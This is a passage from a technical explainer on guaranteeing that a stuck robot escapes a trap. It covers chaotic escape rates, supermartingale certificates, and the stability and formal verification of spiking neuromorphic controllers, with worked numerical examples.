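Apart from 0, these are the squared sines of 60, 30, 15, 7.5 degrees and so on. A starting value drawn at random from the interval has probability zero of being one of these, but 0, 0.25 and 0.75 are plausible default values.

Other traps have far more exceptions. In *Chaos in the Lorenz Equations*, Mischaikow and Mrozek (1995) used the Conley index to prove that the Lorenz equations are chaotic for certain parameters other than the usual ones. They followed trajectories that repeatedly cross a plane, and chose two rectangles in it. For every endless sequence of zeros and ones, at least one trajectory returns to the rectangles forever in a pattern that encodes the sequence. If the rectangles were a trap, trajectories from uncountably many starting points would never leave it. The set of these trajectories is unstable, so arbitrarily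 small disturbances can push a trajectory off it.

In this proof, chaos also affects the arrows by enlarging each cell's image. Following the equations from one crossing to the next in a single calculation would have enlarged the image by a factor of about a million. Mischaikow and Mrozek stopped at a series of intermediate planes and started again from small cells at each one, which reduced the factor to about 30. They still needed about 700,000 small cubes to cover one rectangle.

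Escape takes ever longer as the start gets closer to an exception, so a deterministic guarantee with a deadline must exclude a small neighbourhood around each exception as well as the exception itself. The twenty-cell proof does this. The alternative is to state what fraction of starts escape by a given time.

### How quickly the others get out

Mathematicians study this fraction by making a hole in a chaotic system and removing every trajectory that enters it. *On Escape rate for subshift with Markov measure* (2024) traces the subject to a 1979 paper by Pianigiani and Yorke. If $p_n$ is the probability that a trajectory is still inside after $n$ steps, the escape rate is

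$$\rho=\lim_{n\to\infty}-\frac1n\ln p_n$$

If $\rho$ is positive, $p_n$ falls roughly like $e^{-\rho n}$. With a rate of 0.05 per step, 1 per cent of starts remain when $e^{-0.05n}=0.01$, which gives $n=\ln(100)/0.05\approx92$ steps. One in a million remain after about 276 steps.

For the wedged robot, with starting values drawn from the signal's long-run distribution, the exact result is

$$p_n\approx(0.82+0.77\,n)\,2^{-n}$$

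The rate is therefore $\ln2$, or 0.69 per step. A robot that draws independent random values from the same distribution has a rate of only 0.23. This is why the chaotic robot was less likely to stay stuck for long.

A formula explains where the rate comes from. For many strongly chaotic systems,

$$\rho=\sum\lambda^{+}-h$$

where the sum contains the positive Lyapunov exponents of the trajectories that never escape, and $h$, their entropy, is the exponential rate at which the number of distinguishable trapped trajectories grows with time. Faster separation speeds up escape, while a greater variety of trapped trajectories slows it down. In the wedged robot's trap, the variety grows too slowly to give any entropy, so the rate equals the exponent at 0.75. *Recent advances in open billiards with some open problems* (2010) lists how widely the formula holds as an open question.

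The position of the exit can matter as much as its size. In the doubling map, $x\to2x \bmod 1$, an exit from 0 to 0.25 leaves about 11 per cent of random starts still inside after ten steps, while an exit of the same size from 0.25 to 0.5 leaves only 0.6 per cent. The first exit is slower because it contains the fixed point 0. A number near 0 stays near it for several steps, so visits to that exit come in clusters with long gaps between them. Bunimovich and Yurchenko (2008) prove a general version for a class of strongly chaotic maps in *Where to place a hole to achieve a maximal escape rate*. They compare exits of equal size by the shortest cycle that passes through each, and escape is fastest through the exit whose shortest cycle is longest. A designer therefore can't judge a chaotic search by how often the signal takes useful values.

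We can't safely assume an exponential law for every robot. In *Poincaré recurrences and transient chaos in systems with leaks*, Altmann and Tél (2008) show that in weakly chaotic systems the exponential phase eventually gives way to a much slower power law. Suppose that 1 per cent of robots are still stuck after 92 steps. If escape stayed exponential at a rate of 0.05 per step, half of those would be free within another 14 steps. If the share still stuck instead fell in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of steps, it would take another 92. An engineer who fitted an exponential curve to short tests would therefore underestimate how long some robots stay stuck.

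The rate also depends on what we assume about the starting states. If a system has an ergodic long-run distribution, meaning that it doesn't split into separate parts with no trajectories between them, almost every trajectory reaches the exit, as *Maximal escape rate for shifts* (2021) notes. It would be difficult to prove that a robot and its surroundings have such a distribution. And the memory of a robot that has just become stuck may be far from typical, because the events that trapped it also shaped its memory.

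### A countdown that holds on average

If the controller uses random numbers, the engineer can replace the strict countdown by a supermartingale, a function whose expected value doesn't rise from one step to the next. To prove escape, the function $W$ must never be negative, and its expected value must fall by at least some $\varepsilon>0$ at every stuck state:

$$\mathbb E\big[W(s_{t+1})\mid s_t=s\big]\le W(s)-\varepsilon$$

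The robot then escapes with probability one, in at most $W(s)/\varepsilon$ steps on average.

Suppose that a wedged robot turns in a random direction at every step, and each turn has a 20 per cent chance of freeing it. Set $W=5$ while the robot is stuck and $W=0$ once it is free. From a stuck position, the expected value of $W$ after one step is $0.8\times5=4$. $W$ therefore falls by 1 per step on average while the robot is stuck, so the robot needs at most five steps on average to get free.

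An average guarantees only that the chance of still being stuck after $n$ steps is at most $5/n$, which reaches 1 per cent after 500 steps. But here $W$ also shrinks to 80 per cent of its value at each step. This gives the much better bound $0.8^n$, which falls below 1 per cent after 21 steps.

Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, found that reinforcement learning can produce such functions. If a trained agent earns 1 for every step it spends free and nothing while stuck, its value function $V$ estimates the total future reward, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. They prove that

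$$W(s)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-V(s)$$

is a valid certificate, provided that $V$ is exact and the average escape time has a common upper limit for all stuck states. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a robot that stays free once it gets out, $V$ is 10 when free and about 6.43 when stuck. $W$ is then 0 and 3.57, and it falls by 0.714 per step on average while the robot is stuck. Dividing 3.57 by 0.714 gives five steps again.

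Abate and colleagues' certificates can also prove that a robot that gets stuck again and again will get free again and again, with probability one. The theorem applies to continuous states, but the experiments used only grid worlds with finitely many states, where they could calculate $V$ exactly. A neural network only approximates a robot's value function, so an engineer would still have to check the inequality at every stuck state.

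Other researchers train the certificate directly. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) cites work by Žikelić and colleagues on learning controllers for random systems that are guaranteed to reach a goal while avoiding danger. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) cites a related framework in which a learner proposes a controller and a certificate, and a verifier checks them.

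### Would random numbers make the proof easier?

Random numbers would usually work just as well for getting the agent unstuck. *Where and When Orbits of Strongly Chaotic Systems Prefer to Go* (2017) observes that strongly chaotic systems resemble random processes in many respects, but a proof about a chaotic system still has to account for exceptional starting states and unstable cycles. An independent random source doesn't have these exceptions because it has no memory.

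The engineer then needs only one fact about the trap: from every stuck state, the robot has at least a probability $p$ of escaping within the next $k$ steps. It follows that

$$P(\text{still stuck after } nk \text{ steps})\le(1-p)^n$$

If the agent needs two hard right turns in a row to escape the trap, the logistic map will never free it, because the map never produces that sequence. If the agent instead turns at random, with a probability of 0.2 for a hard right at each step, then $p=0.04$ and $k=2$, and the bound on the probability that it is still stuck falls below 1 per cent after 226 steps.

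A containment proof like the cart's also holds for random commands within the same limits. But ordinary software generates "random" numbers with a deterministic program. If every robot starts with the same seed, they all make the same moves, and one unlucky sequence could affect the whole fleet. The guarantee that a robot will get unstuck needs a seed from a physical source, or at least an assumption that the generator behaves like a physical source.

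Proving escape requires a model of the trap, whether the agent relies on chaos or noise. An engineer who knows the trap well enough to prove escape may not need an irregular search. For example, if a hard right turn frees the wedged robot, the controller can command one. Irregular motion is more useful when the engineer knows only roughly what kinds of traps to expect.

Suppose the robot has four possible commands, and some sequence of three of them always frees it, but nobody knows which. Each random attempt has a 1 in 64 chance of working, so it takes 293 attempts, or 879 steps, to reduce the chance of remaining stuck below 1 per cent. Trying all 64 sequences in order takes at most 192 steps and is certain to free the robot. But if each attempt shifts the robot slightly and changes which sequence works, a fixed list could miss the right one every time, while random attempts would still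 succeed 1 time in 64. A chaotic search would need its own proof that it produces all 64 sequences from the relevant starting states.

### What 300 successful trials establish

Where no proof is available, engineers can test the escape. They put the robot in the trap many times and count how often it fails to get out before a set deadline. If the failure rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 independent trials is $(1-q)^{300}$. This equals 5 per cent when $q$ is about 0.01, so after 300 successes in a row, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1 per cent. A single failure in 300 raises that bound to about 1.6 per cent. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

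The bound holds only for the distribution of starting states that the engineers tested, including the contents of the controller's memory. If the controller has no random source and the test is a simulation, 300 runs from one memory state are the same trial repeated. The engineers should instead use memory states recorded when robots got stuck, and test the memory's default values separately. Any simulator they use must also reproduce the real robot's statistics, which a chaotic simulation doesn't always do.

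The six-legged robot AMOS-WD06 took about 14 seconds to free a leg from the bigger hole, so 300 trials of that length would need only 70 minutes of searching. Another 300 trials with a random signal in place of the chaotic one would provide the comparison that the original experiments lacked.

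## What has been proved about spiking controllers?

Spiking networks appeal to robot designers because a neuron does little between spikes, so suitable hardware can run on very little power. Researchers have proved that some spiking controllers keep the system they control near its target, and that some small circuits fire in a particular pattern. None of these proofs shows that a robot gets unstuck. The most general stability results rely on making the spiking controller imitate a stable one.

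### Threshold and reset

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one of the simplest spiking models. It stores a potential $\xi$, which follows

$$\dot\xi=-\mu\,\xi+I(t),\qquad \xi\to0\ \text{ when }\ \xi\ge\Delta$$

Here $I$ is the nonnegative input, $\mu$ is the leak rate and $\Delta$ is the threshold. The neuron emits a spike at each reset. Without a leak, a constant input $I$ makes it fire every $\Delta/I$ seconds. With a leak, the potential levels off at $I/\mu$, so an input below $\mu\Delta$ never produces a spike.

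Resets cause problems for methods that track how a small difference between two states changes. If two copies of a controller fire at slightly different times, their plants are a whole pulse apart until the second copy fires. If one copy's potential peaks just above the threshold and the other's just below it, only one fires, and the difference may last much longer. A reachability tool has to split its set of possible states whenever that set straddles a threshold.

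A badly designed loop can also produce infinitely many spikes in finite time. The equations don't define what happens after that, so a stability proof has to rule out this case.

### Holding a plant in place with fixed pulses

*Analysis of a Simple Neuromorphic Controller for Linear Systems* (Petri, Scheres and colleagues, 2024) studies a plant whose single state variable $x$ drifts away from zero at the rate $\dot x=ax$, with $a>0$. One neuron receives $x$ when $x$ is positive, and a second receives $-x$ when $x$ is negative. Each spike moves $x$ towards zero by a fixed amount $\alpha$, so the controller can vary only the timing of its spikes.

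The case without a leak shows why this works. The neuron fires when the integral of $x$ since the last spike reaches $\Delta$. Between spikes, $x$ grows at rate $ax$, so it grows by exactly $a\Delta$. With $a=1$, $\Delta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the plant moves 0.1 away from zero between spikes and each pulse moves it back by 0.5, regardless of its distance from zero.

Pulses of a fixed size can't bring the plant to rest at zero. The proof is therefore of practical stability, which means that the state converges to a small region around the target and the designer can choose how small. For leaky neurons that start at zero, Petri and colleagues prove that after $j$ spikes

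$$|x|\le\gamma^{\,j}\,|x(0)|+2\alpha$$

with $\gamma<1$. The designer picks a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1, and the result holds if

$$\Delta\le\frac{\rho\,\alpha}{\mu+a},\qquad |x(0)|<\frac{\rho+1}{(\rho+1)^2-1}\,\alpha$$

A smaller $\rho$ extends the theorem to initial states farther from zero, but it requires a lower threshold, which makes spikes more frequent. The theorem also guarantees a minimum time between spikes.

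In their simulation, Petri and colleagues used $a=1$, $\alpha=0.5$, $\mu=0.5$ and $\Delta=0.1$, and started the plant at 20. It settled to within 0.375 of zero, inside the theorem's bound of $2\alpha=1$. But the theorem doesn't cover that starting point, because a threshold of $\Delta=0.1$ requires $\rho$ to be at least 0.3, which restricts starting points to within about 0.94 of zero. From those points, a bound of 1 guarantees that the plant stays near zero but not that it moves closer. To cover a starting point of 20, the threshold would have to be about 0.004.

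### One loop, with and without chaos

Practical stability doesn't determine how the state moves inside the small region. For this loop, we can find out by comparing the values of $x$ just after successive spikes. If the time between the spikes is $T$, a small difference in $x$ changes by the factor

$$\frac{\mu+a}{a\,e^{\mu T}+\mu\,e^{-aT}}$$

With a leak, this factor is always below 1, so small errors shrink towards zero. In the simulated example, the plant approaches a regular cycle. It drifts from about 0.19 to 0.31 over 0.45 time units, and the next pulse sends it to −0.19. In this cycle, each spike reduces a small error by about 5 per cent. Without a leak, the factor is exactly 1 and small errors stay the same size.

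Reversing the leak makes the loop chaotic. Suppose the stored potential grows by itself, so that $\dot\xi=0.5\,\xi+I$, and everything else stays the same. After a spike at which $x$ was left positive, the next spike leaves it at

$$x'=\frac{x}{2}+\frac12\sqrt{x^2+0.2\,x}-0.45$$

and negative values follow the mirror image of this rule. The slope is always above 1, so every small error grows, by about 3 per cent per spike when $x$ is near 0.2. Yet the plant moves less than 0.1 away from zero between spikes, and each pulse moves it 0.5 back. It therefore approaches zero from any distance, and once its value after a spike lies between −0.45 and 0.45, it does so after every later spike.

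This loop is chaotic and provably bounded. The direct argument applies to it, but the theorem doesn't because it requires $\mu\ge0$. The chaos serves no purpose here, since it only makes the plant jitter around its target.

### Imitating a stable controller

Petri and colleagues' proof for the first plant relied on an exact formula for its motion between spikes, which made it very hard to extend to larger plants. Petri, Scheres and colleagues (2025), in *Emulation-based Neuromorphic Control for the Stabilization of LTI Systems*, therefore took a different approach. They consider any linear plant

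$$\dot x=Ax+Bu,\qquad y=Cx$$

for which an ordinary controller $u=Ky$ already makes the state settle to zero, and build a spiking controller that imitates it.

With one input and one output, the controller again consists of two neurons, this time without a leak. The designer sets the pulse size and threshold so that $\alpha/\Delta=K$. The total effect of the pulses then never differs much from what the ordinary controller would have delivered for the same measurements:

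$$\left|\int_0^t \big(K\,y(s)-u(s)\big)\,ds\right|\le\alpha_1+\alpha_2$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the two neurons' pulse sizes. Suppose that $K=2$, $\alpha=0.1$, $\Delta=0.05$ and the measurement stays at 3. After 1.01 seconds, the ordinary controller has delivered 6.06 units. The neuron has fired 60 times and delivered 6. The difference is the input still stored in the neuron, so it stays below one pulse.

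To show that such a small difference has only a small effect on the plant, Petri and colleagues define spiky-input-to-state stability. Ordinary input-to-state stability limits the state in terms of the largest value of the input, which is useless here because an ideal spike is infinitely tall. They measure an input $v$ by its largest running total instead:

$$\lVert v\rVert_\star=\sup_{t}\left|\int_0^t v(s)\,ds\right|,\qquad |z(t)|\le\beta(|z(0)|,t)+\gamma\big(\lVert v\rVert_\star\big)$$

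where $\beta$ fades with time. An endless sequence of pulses that alternate between +0.1 and −0.1 has size 0.1 by this measure.

A stable linear system always has this property, and the proof uses integration by parts. For the system $\dot z=Fz+Gv$ with $z(0)=0$, let $V(t)$ be the running total of $v$. Then

$$z(t)=G\,V(t)+\int_0^t F e^{F(t-s)}G\,V(s)\,ds$$

which no longer contains $v$ itself, only its running total. If $F$ is stable, the exponential fades and the integral stays bounded. Applied to the difference between the spiking loop and the ideal trajectory $\bar x$, this gives

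$$|x(t)-\bar x(t)|\le\gamma\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)$$

for all time, from any start. The factor $\gamma$ is now a number that depends only on the plant and the ordinary controller. The designer can make the distance as small as required by shrinking the pulses and thresholds together, at the cost of more spikes.

For the plant $\dot x=x+u$ and pulses that push towards zero, $\gamma$ is 2. With pulses of 0.5, a threshold of 0.1 and neurons that start at zero, a sharper version of the bound implies that the plant stays within 1 of the ideal trajectory, even when it starts at 20.

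Petri and colleagues use a similar argument to rule out infinitely many spikes in a finite time. If the measurement never exceeds $M$, a neuron takes at least $\Delta/M$ to charge from zero to its threshold $\Delta$. The measurement stays bounded over any finite time because the state stays close to a trajectory that is itself bounded over that time.

Their example is a model of an unstable chemical reactor with four state variables, two inputs and two outputs. It takes eight neurons.

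| Pulse and threshold size | Spikes in 10 time units | Guaranteed distance | Distance in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 175 | 3.348 | 1.101 |
| One quarter | 540 | 0.838 | 0.284 |
| One fifteenth | 1,421 | 0.223 | 0.075 |

The guaranteed bound is about three times looser than the simulated result, but it holds for every starting state. It assumes infinitely short pulses. For pulses of finite width, Petri and colleagues prove only that a neuron's output still approximates its input, with twice the error, and they leave the closed loop to future work. Nonlinear plants, which include any walking robot, also remain an open problem.

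The method can't simply use a chaotic controller as its model. Petri and colleagues do show that larger spiking networks can imitate any continuous function of one measurement whose graph consists of straight pieces. The tent map is one such function, so the pulses could match a controller that produces chaos. But the bound on the plant's state depends on the ideal loop being stable. If errors in a one-variable loop grow like $e^{\lambda t}$, the factor $\gamma$ becomes $e^{\lambda t}$, and the guarantee has the same limited horizon as a reachability tool.

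### The same controller with far fewer spikes

The number of spikes affects power use, and the original design can be very wasteful. In *Towards Design of Efficient Neuromorphic Controllers*, Scheres, Steur and Heemels (2026) applied that design to a helicopter model with four state variables, and the controller fired 1,103,666 times in a 25-second simulation.

Most of those spikes cancelled one another. The controller responds strongly to only one weighted combination of its two measurements, so when both measurements are large but that combination is small, the ordinary controller does almost nothing. But in the original design, each neuron receives only one measurement, so neurons that push in opposite directions all fire rapidly.

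Scheres and colleagues instead fed weighted combinations of the measurements to the neurons. They found the weights by singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix $K$ into independent directions and gives the strength of the response in each. This halved the number of neurons to four and cut the spikes to 5,123, less than half a per cent of the original number. The largest error in the simulated output also fell, from 0.70 to 0.49.

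Redesigning the controller with lower gains helped less. The redesigned controller needed 41,317 spikes in the original arrangement and 25,211 in the best alternative. Scheres and colleagues leave open how to imitate controllers with memory, but suggest using recurrent spiking networks. Controllers with memory would include chaotic reservoirs and other recurrent controllers.

### Checking every input with a solver

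Researchers in formal methods use software to check spiking networks directly. Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) converted trained ReLU controllers to spiking ones in *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification*. A spike in these networks can have any whole-number size, so a neuron with threshold 1 and a potential of 4.6 emits a spike of size 4 and keeps 0.6. The network receives the same input for several steps, and its average output becomes the command.

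More steps usually bring the average closer to the original controller's command, but good average accuracy doesn't guarantee that every command stays in range. With three steps, the double-pendulum controller met an accuracy target, but its commands went out of range for some inputs.

To check all inputs, Gupta and colleagues wrote the network's behaviour as linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver then searched for an input that would push a command out of range. If the solver proves that none exists, the limit holds for every permitted input.

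| Controller | Hidden layers | Steps | Commands in range? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear inverted pendulum | 1 of 10 neurons | 10 | Yes | 0.07 s |
| Double pendulum | 2 of 25 | 6 | Yes | 3.7 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 of 25 | 20 | No | 9,963 s |
| Cruise control | 3 of 20 | 5 | No | 7,902 s |
| Larger cruise control | 5 | 5 | No | 15,509 s |

Random simulation was enough to find the violations in the last three controllers. Most of the computing time went into calculating the range of their commands. The slowest case, the larger cruise controller with four steps, took 23,919 seconds (about 6.6 hours). Some violations were small. For the single pendulum, the spiking controller's command could reach −0.510, exceeding the upper limit of −0.543.

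These results cover a single control decision, with every neuron starting at zero. Gupta and colleagues leave the closed loop for future work, so their check can't detect chaos that develops over many decisions. They describe an earlier method by Pradhan and colleagues that modelled the plant and the spiking controller together as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. The method didn't scale to larger networks, and Pradhan and colleagues suggested statistical checking as an alternative.

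### Counting states when neurons fire at random

If each neuron fires with a probability that depends on its potential, the network becomes a Markov chain, a set of states with the probability of moving from each one to the others. *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification* (Yao, De Maria and De Simone, 2025) uses the model checker PRISM to calculate probabilities from every reachable state of such a chain. After each spike, its neurons enter a refractory period in which they first can't fire and then fire less readily.

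The tested circuits had one to three neurons. In one circuit, two neurons inhibit each other. PRISM took 372 milliseconds to calculate that, with probability 1, one neuron eventually stops firing permanently while the other keeps firing. It took another 165 milliseconds to prove that the neuron that stops never fires after step 100. The other checks took between about 1 and 45 milliseconds.

The logic that PRISM uses can also express an escape guarantee. For example, the formula

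$$P_{\ge0.99}\big[F^{\le50}\ \text{free}\big]$$

means that the robot is free within 50 steps with a probability of at least 99 per cent. Unlike a test with 300 trials, the calculation would cover every possible run of the model. But the model would have to include the robot's body and the trap as well as the neurons, and its irregular firing would come from stated probabilities instead of chaos.

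The number of states grows very quickly with the number of neurons. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc, 2026) reduces it with a quotient abstraction, which merges states that behave alike. The paper's tool, CogSpike, rounds connection strengths between −100 and 100 to whole numbers between −3 and 3, and rescales the potentials to match. A chain of four neurons without refractory periods had 6,917 reachable states before rounding and 88 afterwards. With refractory periods, the unrounded chain had 362,289. Zandian Jazi and colleagues estimate that, with refractory periods and a memory limit of 2 gigabytes, PRISM can handle chains of about four neurons without rounding and eight with it.

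Rounding can change whether a neuron fires. An input of strength 80 should fire a neuron with threshold 80, but after rounding the strength is 2 and the threshold is 3, so the neuron doesn't fire. Two inputs of strength 50 shouldn't fire a neuron with threshold 120, but after rounding they add up to 4 and the threshold is also 4, so it fires. Zandian Jazi and colleagues prove that the rounded and original networks disagree only within a limited distance of the threshold. An engineer who verifies the rounded network still has to check that the original stays outside that margin.

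For a chaotic network, even a brief disagreement could change all the later activity. If the neurons don't fire at random, rounding could also replace the chaos with a short cycle, because it leaves so few states. Zandian Jazi and colleagues leave recurrent networks for future work.

### Proofs for inputs of any length

PRISM needs specific numbers for a network's parameters. With a proof assistant, which checks each step of a mathematical argument, one can prove a result for all parameter values that meet a condition. Bahrami, Zucchini and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling and Verifying Neuronal Archetypes in Rocq*, used the proof assistant Rocq to prove properties of small circuits for inputs of any length. At each discrete time step, a neuron in their model adds its new input to a fraction $r$ of its old potential, or discards the old potential if it has just fired.

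One theorem is that a neuron with a single input whose strength is below the threshold can never fire twice in a row. After a spike it retains nothing, and one new input isn't enough to fire it again. If the input strength reaches the threshold, the neuron repeats its input one step later. A chain of $n$ such neurons delays the signal by $n$ steps, for any $n$.

Another theorem shows that a circuit of two neurons can get stuck firing. The neurons excite each other, and every connection is strong enough to make its target fire. If the input is silent at first and then contains two spikes in a row, both neurons fire at every step from then on, whatever input arrives later. If such a pair formed part of a robot's controller, no sensor reading could switch it off, so the designer would need an inhibitory connection or an external reset.

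Bahrami and colleagues proved a representative property for six of the seven basic circuits they studied. They hope to combine these circuits into larger networks, but none of their proofs includes a plant.

### Irregular firing is not always chaos

A spiking network can fire irregularly without being chaotic. The simplest reason is that its input is irregular, and even a neuron that only repeats its input one step later will then fire irregularly. The neurons may also fire at random, as they do in the Markov-chain models.

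The network can also generate irregular activity itself while small errors die out. Suppose two copies of one of Bahrami and colleagues' neurons, with $r=0.5$ and a threshold of 1, receive the same input. While neither fires, the gap between their potentials halves at every step. If both fire together, the gap disappears. But if their potentials are 0.9999 and 1.0001, only the second fires. After a further input of 0.4, their potentials are about 0.9 and 0.4, so the gap has grown from 0.0002 to about 0.5. In a network, the extra spike also reaches other neurons and can change when they fire.

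The stable chaos that Clark mentions, in which the largest Lyapunov exponent is negative, fits this pattern. An engineer can test for it by repeating a simulation twice, once with a very small change to one potential and once with a single spike removed. If only the missing spike has a lasting effect, the network is stable to small errors but not to larger ones.

A negative exponent is therefore less helpful for verification than it seems. A reachability tool can follow a shrinking set until it straddles a neuron's threshold. The tool then has to follow two cases, one where the neuron spikes and one where it doesn't. A large network has many neurons near their thresholds, so the number of cases could grow quickly even though each piece of the set is shrinking.

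### Where a single neuron may be chaotic

A reset isn't essential to a discrete-time neuron model. Chialvo proposed one in 1995 that consists of a smooth map with two variables:

$$x'=x^2e^{\,y-x}+k,\qquad y'=a\,y-b\,x+c$$

Here $x$ is the neuron's voltage, $y$ is a slower recovery variable and $k$ acts as the input current. With $a=0.89$, $c=0.28$ and $k=0.03$, Chialvo's simulation gave regular oscillations at $b=0.6$ and what looked like chaotic bursts at $b=0.18$, where large spikes were often followed by a few smaller ones.

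Pilarczyk, Signerska-Rynkowska and Graff (2022), in *Topological-Numerical Analysis of a Two-Dimensional Discrete Neuron Model*, analysed this map with Morse graphs and interval arithmetic. They kept $a$ and $c$ at Chialvo's values and varied $b$ from 0 to 1 and $k$ from 0.015 to 0.030. They divided this range into small boxes and obtained rigorous results for every parameter value in each box. The results show where recurrent motion can occur, and the Conley index shows where some of it must exist, including unstable motion that ordinary simulation would miss.

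However, a chaotic attractor appears in a Morse graph as a single large recurrent group, and the graph doesn't show the motion inside it. Pilarczyk and colleagues therefore measured how quickly trajectories can return to different parts of the group. They used a clustering algorithm to sort the parameter values into six types of behaviour, one of them chaotic. They describe the clustering as heuristic, so chaos is likely in the regions marked as chaotic but has not been proved there.

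A designer who wants a chaotic spiking neuron could use such a map to choose parameters well inside a marked region. But other inputs to the neuron would change $k$, so the designer would have to check the whole range of inputs the neuron receives while the robot is stuck.

### Adding a chaotic search to a stable controller

Part of the control-theory work could still apply to a robot that needs chaos. Petri and colleagues note that their 2025 result also covers plants with outside disturbances, which add a term proportional to their maximum size. A designer could add a chaotic signal to the plant's input and treat it as a disturbance. The proof would then require only a limit on the signal's size, like the containment proof for the cart.

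In one example, the plant is $\dot x=x+u+d$, where $d$ is a chaotic signal between −1 and 1, and the spiking controller imitates $u=-5x$. The ideal loop is $\dot{\bar x}=-4\bar x+d$, and $\bar x$ ends up within 0.25 of zero. With pulses of 0.05, a threshold of 0.01 and neurons that start at zero, the spiking loop's state $x$ stays within 0.1 of $\bar x$, so it ends up within 0.35 of zero.

This guarantees containment, but keeping the plant near zero also hinders the search. If the exit from a trap is 0.4 from zero, neither a chaotic nor a random signal can move the plant there once it has settled. Lowering the gain from 5 to 3 would let a signal of the same size move the plant up to 0.5 from zero in the ideal loop, but the safe set would have to be wider. It would also take a separate proof to show that the signal pushes the plant in one direction long enough to reach the exit.
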